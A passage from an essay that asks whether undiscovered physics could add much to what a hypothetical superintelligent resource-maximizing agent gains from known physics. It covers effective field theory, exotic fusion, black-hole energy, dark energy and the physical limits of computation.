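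Some heavy particles don't decouple. *Effective Field Theory* gives the example of the top quark, which is heavy because it interacts strongly with the Higgs field, so its effects don't fade as its mass increases. This exception is of little use to an engineer, because the effects already show up in measurements at lower energies. Physicists used such measurements to estimate the top quark's mass before they discovered the particle in 1995.

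A small effect can still be important if nothing else does the same job. Beta decay is a suppressed effect of a heavy particle, but the Sun depends on the same weak force. When two protons fuse there, one has to turn into a neutron, and no stronger force can make that happen. Unknown physics could be useful in the same way if it allowed something that known physics forbids. For example, many theories that unify the forces predict that protons eventually decay, which would release most of the energy in their mass. Experiments show that if protons decay in the ways tested most closely, their average lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years, so a kilogram of matter would go over ten million years, on average, between decays. An agent could use this as a power source only if it found a way to speed up the decay enormously.

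### Undiscovered particles and forces

The fifth step of the argument relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron by exchanging some other particle with it. Crossing symmetry relates the strength of that process to that of another, in which an electron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle) annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. Therefore, if X can push on ordinary matter, a collider with enough energy can make it.

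Even if the collider's instruments could not detect X directly, X would still make the Z particle decay faster, as does each kind of light particle that the Z can turn into. The Large Electron–Positron Collider measured the Z's decay rate, and the result corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, compared with the three kinds that physicists know of. Carroll concludes that no undiscovered particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos have almost no effect on matter. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom in the body.

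A heavier X could be beyond the reach of present colliders, but its numbers would be limited, because all X particles together can't outweigh the dark matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If each had a mass of 10¹² eV, there could be at most about one in every three litres of space near the Earth, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a single litre of air.

There might also be a new force that, like gravity, is too weak to notice between individual particles but strong enough to matter between large objects. Experimenters have looked for one by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. They have ruled out any such force stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times as strong as gravity, but that would be only about 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

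Carroll lists several ways the argument could fail. One is a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it but a melon made of the same particles doesn't. Another is a hidden pattern in the seemingly random outcomes of quantum measurements. A resource maximizer might find either very useful. But it would look for them by testing unusual arrangements of matter at ordinary energies, so they give it no reason to build a larger collider.

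### From everyday objects to machines

*Physics in 100 Years* (Wilczek, 2015) similarly says that the Core Theory "completes, for practical purposes, the analysis of matter", and that physicists have tested it more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology, engineering or astrophysics requires. Over the next century, Wilczek expects physicists to see protons decay and to discover several new kinds of particle. He also expects self-reproducing machines, three-dimensional computers that repair themselves, and very dense energy storage in atomic nuclei, none of which depends on the new particles.

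Known physics could explain everyday objects without predicting everything that anyone could build. The limits on undiscovered particles show that they play no part in the objects around us, but an engineer can make things that don't exist in nature. If a useful particle is absent only because it is rare, an agent with enough power could manufacture it. Ruling out new technology therefore requires showing that any new particle would be too hard to make, too short-lived or too hard to control.

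Carroll addresses this question more briefly. He points out that undiscovered particles either require huge accelerators to produce and then disappear almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate. He finds technological uses for them "hard to imagine", which is a weaker claim than his conclusion about everyday life.

### Neutron stars, black holes and the dark universe

Carroll's definition of everyday life excludes neutron stars, black holes, dark matter and dark energy. A cosmic engineer might work with all of them.

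The Core Theory includes gravity only where it is weak. A common measure of gravity's strength is GM/rc², where *G* is Newton's constant, *M* is an object's mass, *r* is the distance from its centre and *c* is the speed of light. This is about 10⁻⁹ at the Earth's surface and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at the Sun's, but around 0.2 at the surface of a neutron star and 0.5 at the edge of a black hole that isn't rotating. General relativity still applies where gravity is strong, and astronomers have tested it. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two neutron stars orbiting each other. Their orbit is shrinking as gravitational waves carry energy away, at a rate that agrees with the theory to within about 0.2%. The gravitational waves that the LIGO detectors recorded from two merging black holes in 2015 also matched the theory, as did the image of the shadow of a black hole in the galaxy M87 that astronomers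 published in 2019.

An agent can therefore rely on general relativity for orbits, clocks and gravitational waves outside a black hole, where it would also have to extract any energy. The theory breaks down at the centre, where it predicts infinite density, but this matters little for engineering because, according to the same theory, nothing that happens inside can affect anything outside. Quantum effects near the edge are more important. Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes slowly evaporate by emitting radiation, but nobody has observed this. Any power plant that used small black holes to turn matter into energy would depend on that radiation.

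Known laws may be enough to describe the matter inside neutron stars. Its particles have energies of a few hundred million eV, well within the range that colliders have explored. Physicists don't know exactly how it behaves because they can't solve the equations for matter several times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Wilczek expects better calculations of nuclear properties to allow much more accurate models of these stars.

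Dark matter is a gap in known physics. The universe contains about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, and general relativity describes its gravitational pull but not what it consists of. It has no noticeable effect on everyday life because it is spread so thinly. At its estimated density near the Sun, a volume the size of the Earth contains only about half a kilogram. But dark matter makes up most of a galaxy's mass, so an agent that wants to use all of that mass would need to know how to use dark matter, which known physics doesn't explain.

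Dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, affects how much matter the agent can ever reach. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy per unit volume of empty space. Physicists are still testing whether dark energy is constant (*The Disordered Universe 2025*, 2026). Estimates of its value based on the known quantum fields differ from the value astronomers infer by more than 50 orders of magnitude. Koberinski and Smeenk, in *Λ and the limits of effective field theory*, conclude from this mismatch that general relativity isn't an effective field theory in every situation. Effective field theory works for spacetimes that barely change, or that become flat far from any object. In an expanding universe, they argue, high and low energies can't be cleanly separated, so physicists can't assume that unknown high-energy effects will cancel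 out or shrink.

Other physicists respond to the mismatch by keeping the effective field theory method and changing the theory of gravity. If Koberinski and Smeenk are right, the argument from effective field theory still applies to a machine in the solar system, where spacetime is nearly flat, but it would give an agent much less assurance about the fate of the universe.

### What people have done with particle discoveries

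Later discoveries in particle physics have been much less useful than the first ones, which led to some of the most important technologies of the twentieth century. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, and seven years later John Ambrose Fleming built the first electronic valve. Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911, and physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Carl Anderson discovered the positron in 1932, and doctors were using positrons to locate brain tumours by the early 1950s.

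| Particle | Discovered | Average lifetime | Main use outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 1897 | Stable | Electronics |
| Neutron | 1932 | About 15 minutes outside a nucleus | Nuclear reactors |
| Positron | 1932 | Stable until it meets an electron | Medical scanning |
| Muon | 1936 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ seconds | Imaging the insides of volcanoes and pyramids |
| Charged pion | 1947 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ seconds | Experimental cancer treatment, since abandoned |
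| W and Z | 1983 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds | None |
| Top quark | 1995 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds | None |
| Higgs boson | 2012 | About 10⁻²² seconds | None |

According to Carroll, the pion is arguably the last newly discovered particle or force that anyone has put to use. The Higgs boson was discovered too recently for its lack of uses to be strong evidence, but the W and Z bosons have gone unused for longer than it took to get from the discovery of the nucleus to the first reactor.

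The most useful discoveries concerned things that were already abundant or easy to obtain. Every wire contains electrons, every atom has a nucleus, and some radioactive atoms emit positrons by themselves. Most of the radioactive atoms used in medical scanning are made in small accelerators that need only about 10 to 20 million eV per particle. The W and Z, by contrast, exist for only about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds after a high-energy collision. At close to the speed of light, they travel about 10⁻¹⁶ metres in that time, a fraction of the width of a proton.

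Medical scanning also shows why learning about the W boson made so little practical difference. Many scanners use positrons from fluorine-18, which decays through the weak force and so depends on the W. The designers needed to know how often fluorine-18 decays and how much energy it releases. They could measure both, and Fermi's theory was already accurate enough for any calculation they might make.

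Heavy particles usually decay quickly because they can turn into many combinations of lighter ones, and the process is faster when more energy is available. The muon and the tau are heavier relatives of the electron that decay through the weak force, and the rate of each type of decay increases as roughly the fifth power of the mass. The tau is 16.8 times as heavy as the muon, so the same type of decay is about 1.3 million times as fast. The tau can also decay in other ways, so its lifetime is about 8 million times shorter than the muon's.

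### Fusing bottom quarks

A reaction that would release an unusual amount of energy illustrates the problem. In *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons* (Karliner and Rosner, 2017), two physicists calculate what would happen if particles containing bottom quarks fused. A baryon is a particle with three quarks, such as a proton. The reaction starts with two baryons that each contain one bottom quark and two light quarks. The quarks rearrange themselves into a baryon with both bottom quarks and an ordinary proton or neutron. Because the bottom quarks bind together very strongly, the products have less mass than the original baryons. In millions of eV,

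2 × 5,620 − (10,162 + 939) ≈ 138.

The uncertainty is about 12 million eV, because the mass of the baryon with two bottom quarks is a prediction. The same reaction releases 12 million eV with charm quarks, which are lighter, and absorbs energy with strange quarks.

The fusion of deuterium and tritium in a hydrogen bomb releases about 18 million eV, so the bottom-quark reaction releases nearly eight times as much energy. Karliner was frightened when he first realized this, according to Scientific American's *The Subatomic Discovery That Physicists Considered Keeping Secret*, and he and Rosner consulted colleagues before publishing. They agreed that a chain reaction was impossible because bottom quarks last only about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds).

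That is long enough for the reaction, which takes around 10⁻²³ seconds once two baryons meet. But a particle containing a bottom quark travels about a millimetre before decaying, even with an energy of 10 billion eV, so there is no time to collect enough of them to use as fuel.

Longer-lived quarks would make the reaction easier to use, but they would not make it a source of energy. Ordinary matter contains no supply of bottom quarks, so the agent would have to make them. The two original baryons together have a mass of more than 11 billion eV. Even if two ordinary protons supplied part of that, the agent would have to provide over 9 billion eV, and the fusion would return less than 2% of it. The bottom quarks would release more energy when they decayed, but this would only return what the agent had put in, leaving it with ordinary matter and no net gain.

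The reaction's advantage over deuterium-tritium fusion is also smaller per unit of mass. Bottom-quark baryons are so heavy that the 138 million eV released is only about 1.2% of their mass, compared with 0.4% for deuterium and tritium.

### A heavy particle that lasts

A heavy particle can be stable if every possible decay would break a conservation law. The proton, for example, is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and no one has observed it decay.

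Akhmedov (2021), in *Nuclear Fusion Catalyzed by Doubly Charged Scalars*, describes how a new particle of this kind might be useful. Several proposed extensions of the Standard Model include a heavy particle with twice the electron's charge. If it is long-lived, the negatively charged version could hold two deuterium nuclei so close together that they fuse without high temperatures or pressures, and it would survive to catalyze further reactions.

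Muons can catalyse fusion in a similar way, but each one catalyses only about 100 reactions before sticking to a helium nucleus. Those reactions release about 1.7 billion eV, at most a fifth of the energy needed to produce and handle the muon. Akhmedov calculates that each doubly charged particle could catalyse about 3.5 billion fusion cycles before sticking to a lithium nucleus, releasing 7 × 10¹⁶ eV, or about a hundredth of a joule.

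Making the particles would still take far more energy than that. The agent would have to free them from the lithium and reuse them many times. Freeing them would take only about a billionth of the energy they release in each round. The process would yield net energy only if the particles lasted at least 30,000 years. If some survive from the early universe, the agent might extract them from rock instead of making them.

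No one has found such a particle. *Long-lived doubly charged scalars in the left-right symmetric model* (Akhmedov, Dev and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which it could outlast the present age of the universe, and uses collider data to set a lower limit of about 700 billion eV on its mass. The paper also discusses seven unusual events recorded at the Large Hadron Collider, where the expected background was about 0.7. A long-lived doubly charged particle could explain these events, but when the paper was written, later data had neither confirmed the excess nor ruled it out.

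This is the best case against the idea that heavy new particles must be useless. It also shows that a particle can be very useful to people without adding much to a resource maximizer's total. The reaction turns about 0.3% of the deuterium's mass into energy, a smaller fraction than the Sun gets from turning hydrogen into helium. An agent that can already control stars would have a convenient new way to build small reactors, but its gain factor could be tiny.

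### The objection from past overconfidence

Physicists have underestimated both how much physics was left to discover and what engineers could do with it. In 1894 Albert Michelson suggested that most of the underlying principles of physics had probably been established. Within three years, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in 1938, and the first nuclear reactor started in Chicago in 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

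Carroll replies that older theories gave no indication of where they would fail. Newton's law of gravity works well for most planets, but nothing in it shows whether it will break down for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or something else. Astronomers had to find out by observation. In an effective field theory, physicists know which conditions to worry about, mainly high energies, and can estimate how large the errors will be elsewhere, which Michelson could not do.

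The philosopher Laura Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that this doesn't remove the problem, because the framework physicists use to estimate their errors could itself turn out to be false, as successful theories often have. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) quotes her point that the calculations are only as reassuring as the range of theories they cover. The true high-energy theory may not be a quantum field theory.

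In *A Problem of Scale*, Ruetsche (2025) also questions the standard explanation of why high-energy terms fade. To compare the strengths of different interactions, physicists convert them to pure numbers by multiplying each by a power of the cutoff energy. Most of the fading in the explanation comes from this multiplier, which changes as they lower the cutoff. The numbers wouldn't fade in this way if physicists used a fixed energy instead, and Ruetsche sees no obvious reason not to use one.

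She challenges the explanation of why the Standard Model has such a simple mathematical form. An engineer needs only the more modest claim that heavy particles have small effects on low-energy processes, which experiments directly support. Fermi's theory remained accurate for beta decay after physicists found the W boson, whatever convention they used for the strength of the interaction. Her more general worry is harder to dismiss, but a new framework would still have to reproduce the results of existing experiments. It could surprise an engineer only in untested conditions or through effects too small for anyone to have noticed.

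Small effects sometimes become important as technology improves. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day compared with clocks on the ground. This is less than one part in a billion and would not have mattered to an engineer in 1900, but without a correction, navigation errors would grow by kilometres a day.

Rutherford made a different kind of mistake. He knew about neutrons and uranium but misjudged what they could do together. Slow neutrons can split uranium at energies well below 1 eV, so nobody needed a more powerful accelerator to discover fission. Physicists had no good theory of nuclear forces in 1933. Today they know the underlying equations but still can't calculate fission directly from them. Rutherford's example is therefore a better reason to doubt confident claims about the limits of technology than to expect useful new particles.

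### Unsolved problems within known laws

In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry and much of physics, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. Wilczek thinks the first claim looks better than ever. The second is still largely true, because an exact description of a quantum system grows exponentially with its size. Describing 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

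Knowing the laws leaves a great deal of engineering undone. Wilczek asks whether any material could support a space elevator, and whether any could carry electricity without resistance at room temperature. Both questions are about electrons and nuclei, and physicists will not answer them with a collider. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a ceramic that loses its electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any material then known. Physicists still disagree about exactly how such ceramics work, but few think the explanation requires a new fundamental law. Quantum computers required new ideas about how to use quantum mechanics, but the laws they depend on have been known for decades.

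In the break-even formula, R is the total the agent can achieve with known physics. It should include materials, computers and reactors the agent has yet to invent, as well as those it can already build. Otherwise the agent will credit a collider with improvements the agent could have made in a chemistry laboratory.

This affects when the agent should do its research. A young superintelligence can probably make many improvements within known laws that take few resources, and by the resource balance principle it should make most of them first. Once it runs out, discovering new laws is the only way left to improve its technology, even if the chance of finding useful ones is small. By then it may also control a large part of the galaxy, so it would have far more to lose from a dangerous experiment.

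## How much more energy and computation could new physics provide?

A discovery that multiplies the agent's total by 140 has a gain factor of 139. The gain factor depends on what the agent could do without the discovery. A process that turned matter completely into energy would greatly help an agent that relied on nuclear fusion, but would add little for one that already got its energy from black holes.

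The gain also depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants to own as much matter as possible has little use for a better way of converting it into energy, while one that wants energy or computation has more to gain.

### The energy in a kilogram of matter

Since E = mc², every kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly what humanity uses in an hour and a quarter. Most ways of getting energy from matter release only a small share of this.

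| Process | Share of mass released as energy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | About 0.00000002% | Tiny yield |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% | Uranium is rare |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 0.38% | Tritium barely exists in nature |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | The first step is extremely slow |
| Accretion onto a black hole that isn't rotating | 5.7% | The plant must operate close to a black hole |
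| Accretion onto a black hole rotating as fast as possible | 42% | The black hole must keep almost its maximum spin |
| Hawking radiation | Nearly 100% in principle | Natural black holes are too cold, and small ones are very hard to make and feed |

The figures for fission and for deuterium and tritium come from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization could spread between galaxies.

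A typical star leaves most of its fuel unused, radiating only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). An agent that took stars apart and fused all their hydrogen in its own reactors would turn about 0.7% of the mass into energy, roughly ten times what it would get by surrounding the stars with solar panels. Fusing the helium into heavier elements, up to iron, would raise the yield only to about 0.9%.

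Accretion releases a much larger share of matter's energy. Matter falling towards a black hole usually forms a spinning disc, and friction in the disc turns the energy of the fall into heat and light. This continues until the matter reaches the innermost stable orbit and plunges in. Around a black hole that isn't rotating, matter in that orbit has √(8/9) of its original energy, so it has released 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7%. Rotation lets matter orbit closer to the hole, and at the maximum possible spin the share released rises to 1 − 1/√3, or 42%.

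In practice, the disc's own light slows the black hole's rotation slightly, which limits the yield to about 32% unless the agent corrects for it. The light also pushes back on incoming matter, which limits how fast the black hole can be fed. At 42% efficiency and the highest steady rate, a black hole with the mass of the Sun would need almost 200 million years to swallow another Sun's worth of matter. That is a short time for an agent that expects to operate for billions of years, and the agent could feed many black holes at once.

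Hawking radiation could release nearly all the energy in matter's mass, but a black hole's temperature falls as its mass rises. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. The cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so the black hole would absorb more energy than it emits. A black hole of a billion kilograms would be hot enough to emit over a thousand times as much power as humanity uses, but without added matter it would evaporate in less than 20 years. To maintain its mass, the agent would have to push more than half a kilogram of matter every second into an object hundreds of times narrower than a proton. Nobody knows how to do this, or how to make such a black hole.

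Complete conversion would therefore release about 140 times as much energy as hydrogen fusion (100 ÷ 0.7), but only about 2.4 times as much as the most efficient accretion (100 ÷ 42). The second figure may be too high, because the agent can recover some of the energy that falls into the black hole. Up to 29% of the mass of a rapidly rotating black hole is rotational energy, which general relativity allows an agent outside to extract.

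### Processes that would destroy protons

Fusion and fission release so little of the energy in matter because they only rearrange protons and neutrons. In every reaction physicists have observed, the number of these and other baryons, minus the number of antibaryons, stays the same. Antimatter can annihilate ordinary matter completely, but making the antimatter takes at least as much energy as the annihilation releases. To gain energy by converting matter completely, the agent would need a way to destroy baryons without using antimatter.

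The Standard Model itself predicts a process that could, in principle, turn hydrogen entirely into radiation and neutrinos. At temperatures above about 2 × 10¹⁵ degrees, the fields that carry the weak force can change in a way that turns nine quarks, the contents of three protons or neutrons, into three antileptons (positrons, their heavier relatives, or antineutrinos). During this change, the fields pass through an unstable arrangement called a sphaleron, which has an energy of about 9 × 10¹² eV. Physicists think the process was common just after the Big Bang, but nobody has observed it.

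The difficulty is containment, because at that temperature a volume the size of an atom would hold the energy equivalent of a few kilograms of mass. The physical laws are known, but the conditions are far beyond what any existing machine can produce. Sphalerons would give the agent more energy than accretion, by the same factor of 2.4. If the agent could already use Hawking radiation, sphalerons would give it the same energy sooner, and perhaps with fewer resources.

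Magnetic monopoles would make converting matter into energy much easier. These are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, and many theories that unify the forces predict them. In some of these theories, a proton that touches a monopole decays at once, while the monopole survives and can destroy another proton. A small supply of monopoles could therefore convert any amount of matter. Their predicted mass is around 10²⁵ eV or more, nearly a trillion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, so looking for monopoles left over from the early universe would be more practical than making them.

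Another possibility is Q-balls, hypothetical lumps of a field that, like protons, carries baryon number. In some theories, a large Q-ball can store baryon number using much less energy than protons do. It would absorb protons and neutrons and release most of their mass as lighter particles. The agent would need to find or make a Q-ball, and there is no evidence that they exist.

Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter in which up, down and strange quarks mix freely instead of forming protons and neutrons. If it is more stable than iron, converting ordinary matter into it would release energy, perhaps as much as 10% of the matter's mass in the most favourable models. That is about 14 times the yield of hydrogen fusion, but less than a quarter of the yield of the most efficient black hole accretion. The known theory of the strong force should already determine whether strange matter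 is stable, but physicists can't solve its equations well enough to tell.

Monopoles and Q-balls would mainly offer smaller, simpler power plants to an agent that can already extract energy from black holes. Getting the same energy sooner would be worth little. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching lightweight probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, so a shortage of power would barely delay the agent's expansion. Most of the fuel would still be there when the probes arrived, because stars lose little of their mass as light.

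### Dark matter and dark energy

The agent could also get more energy by using kinds of matter that are now useless. According to Sandberg and colleagues, stars make up less than 1% of the mass a civilization could reach with probes launched at 99% of the speed of light, while gas between galaxies makes up about 14% and dark matter about 85%. The gas is ordinary matter, but Ord (2021) warns in *The Edges of Our Universe* that it may be too thinly spread to use.

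Sandberg and colleagues suggest that dark matter might supply energy by annihilation. This would work only if its particles can annihilate each other, which some candidate particles can't do usefully. If the agent could convert all of it, dark matter would provide about 5.6 times as much energy as all the ordinary matter in the same region.

Black holes offer a partial alternative that needs no new laws. They absorb dark matter as well as ordinary matter, and eventually return its mass as Hawking radiation. But dark matter has almost no friction, so it doesn't form a bright disc as it falls in. The agent would have to use small black holes or wait for large ones to evaporate. A black hole with a billion times the mass of the Sun will remain colder than the background radiation for another 520 billion years, and would then take more than 10⁹⁰ years to evaporate.

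Dark energy is harder to assess. It makes up about 69% of the energy in the region the agent could affect, but it is spread so thinly that a volume the size of the Earth contains only about 8 milligrams. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the total keeps growing as space expands. Ord notes that if anyone could extract it, it would eventually dwarf every other source, but Sandberg and colleagues consider it unusable in principle.

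On present knowledge, Sandberg and colleagues are more convincing. A power plant needs energy to flow from a higher state to a lower one, but a cosmological constant is the same everywhere, so releasing its energy would take something like vacuum decay. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even slightly changing the density of dark energy, if possible, might be just as destructive.

### The size of the reachable universe

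The expansion of the universe limits how much matter the agent can collect, however efficiently it uses that matter. Even light sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and it shrinks a little every year. After about 150 billion years, an agent that had never left the Milky Way could reach only the galaxy's few dozen neighbours.

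Probes travel more slowly than light, and the expansion of the universe slows them further as they coast. They also need fuel to stop when they arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three different rockets for slowing down a 30-gram self-replicating machine.

| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Distance reached (light years) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
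| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

(They count only bright galaxies, which is why their totals are so much lower than Ord's.)

Moving from fission to antimatter lets probes reach about 36 times as many galaxies, but antimatter is already part of known physics. It can store energy very compactly, though it is useless as a source. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention magnetic sails, which would slow a probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Once the agent can travel at 99% of the speed of light, a faster engine adds little, because even light would reach only about one and a half times the volume. Probes that stopped along the way to regain speed could close most of that gap, and only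 faster-than-light travel could reach farther than light.

Better energy conversion would be more valuable to an agent that wanted to gather matter in one place. Suppose a spacecraft has to change its speed by half the speed of light. In the best case, where its exhaust leaves at the speed of light, 58% of its original mass remains. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, only about 0.15% remains. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that even with perfect engines, an agent bringing matter back from across the reachable universe would use up more than 90% of it on the way. Most resource maximizers would do better to use matter where they found it.

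### Is dark energy changing?

Ord's limit assumes dark energy is a cosmological constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. For a cosmological constant, *w* is exactly −1. If *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the agent can still reach only a finite number of galaxies. If it stays above −1/3, there is no such limit. If it stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

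In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, produced evidence that *w* has changed over time. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) puts that evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the DESI team combined with its own data. At 3 standard deviations, chance alone would produce such a large difference about once in 370 attempts. Particle physicists usually want 5, or about one in two million.

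Later work hasn't settled the question. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combine six years of observations by the Dark Energy Survey with data from DESI and the cosmic background radiation. Their best estimate has *w* at about −0.82 now and lower in the past, which differs from a cosmological constant by 3.0 standard deviations. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, try five formulas for how *w* might change and find differences of 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. But *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) cites several analyses that find the result fragile, including a model comparison that slightly favours a cosmological constant.

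Even a confirmed result wouldn't settle the universe's future. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) argues that measurements of the expansion can't show whether dark energy is changing or general relativity needs correcting. The measurements also cover only the past. The expansion is still accelerating (Lea, 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*), but the same data are compatible with very different endings.

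If *w* stays at −0.82 forever, Ord's equations imply that the distance light can reach rises from 16.5 to about 22.7 billion light years, which makes the reachable volume about 2.6 times as large. If *w* instead keeps rising according to the formula that Abbott and colleagues fitted, it will pass −1/3 before distances in the universe have doubled. Dark energy would then fade, and the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear.

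The universe might also collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits the data with a very light hypothetical particle and a negative cosmological constant. In its best-fitting model, the universe lasts 33 billion years in total, which leaves about 19 billion. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model and finds a 93.8% preference for a future change that could also lead to collapse, though that percentage applies only if the model is right. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls collapse a "remote possibility".

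The evidence isn't yet strong enough to replace Ord's estimate, but the agent would have good reason to collect more of it. If the universe were going to collapse in 19 billion years, the agent should expand faster and avoid long-term storage, while if dark energy were fading, it would benefit from waiting. In either case, the discovery would come from telescopes and would change R (the total that known physics allows) without giving the agent any new technology.

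### The limits on computation

Three limits apply to any computer, whatever it is made of. The first, Landauer's principle, concerns energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer can avoid most of the cost by using reversible steps, which never discard information, but it still has to erase its errors.

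The second limit is on speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, whether it divides that energy among many processors or gives it all to one.

The third limit, on memory, comes from Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold no more than

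2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. For a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, this is about 10⁴² bits.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied such limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Assuming that the laptop stores information in radiation, Lloyd estimated its memory at about 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's limit.

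Such a machine would be a ball of plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun produces. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity also limits the accuracy of the computer's clock, which would reduce its maximum speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel calculations and a billion for serial ones.

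Lloyd also considered a cooler design that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and processes it with ordinary electromagnetic forces. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second and uses about 1,000 watts. Even if each arithmetic operation counts as a thousand simple logical steps, the B200 is more than 20 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's cooler design. Each of those steps would use about 150,000 times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit at room temperature.

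Closing most of this gap is an engineering problem. New particles wouldn't remove the limits, which follow from quantum mechanics, thermodynamics and gravity. They could increase the memory of Lloyd's hot laptop, because each additional kind of low-mass particle provides more ways to store information. But according to Lloyd, ten thousand times as many kinds would give only ten times as much memory.

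Speed also matters less to a resource maximizer with trillions of years available, because it can run its computers slowly. But erasing errors still takes energy, so its total computation depends mainly on how many bits it can erase before its resources run out.

### Would the agent compute more by waiting?

Under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in colder surroundings. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so Sandberg and colleagues propose that an advanced civilization might aestivate, as some animals do when they sleep through the summer. It would collect and store resources now and do most of its computing much later.

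If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the universe will cool from 2.7 kelvin to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in around 1.4 trillion years. It will then stop cooling, because its expansion produces faint radiation at that temperature. At that temperature, each joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, used then, would power more computation than the observable universe used now.

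They don't expect anyone to achieve the full multiplier, because at the lowest temperature a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule could erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

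Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument measures the wrong resource. An agent erases bits by using up negentropy, the difference between a system's present disorder and the most disorder it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The agent doesn't have to send its waste heat into the background radiation. It can use the temperature difference between two objects to move disorder from its memory into the colder one, and continue until they reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase in this way is

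N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where *S* is the objects' disorder (entropy) at the start and S_max is the most they could have. The temperature of the background doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting gains nothing.

Sandberg and colleagues assumed a store that could supply energy but couldn't absorb disorder. Bennett and colleagues show that waiting does help in that case, but the present universe is full of stars, planets and gas at different temperatures, which can absorb enormous amounts of disorder.

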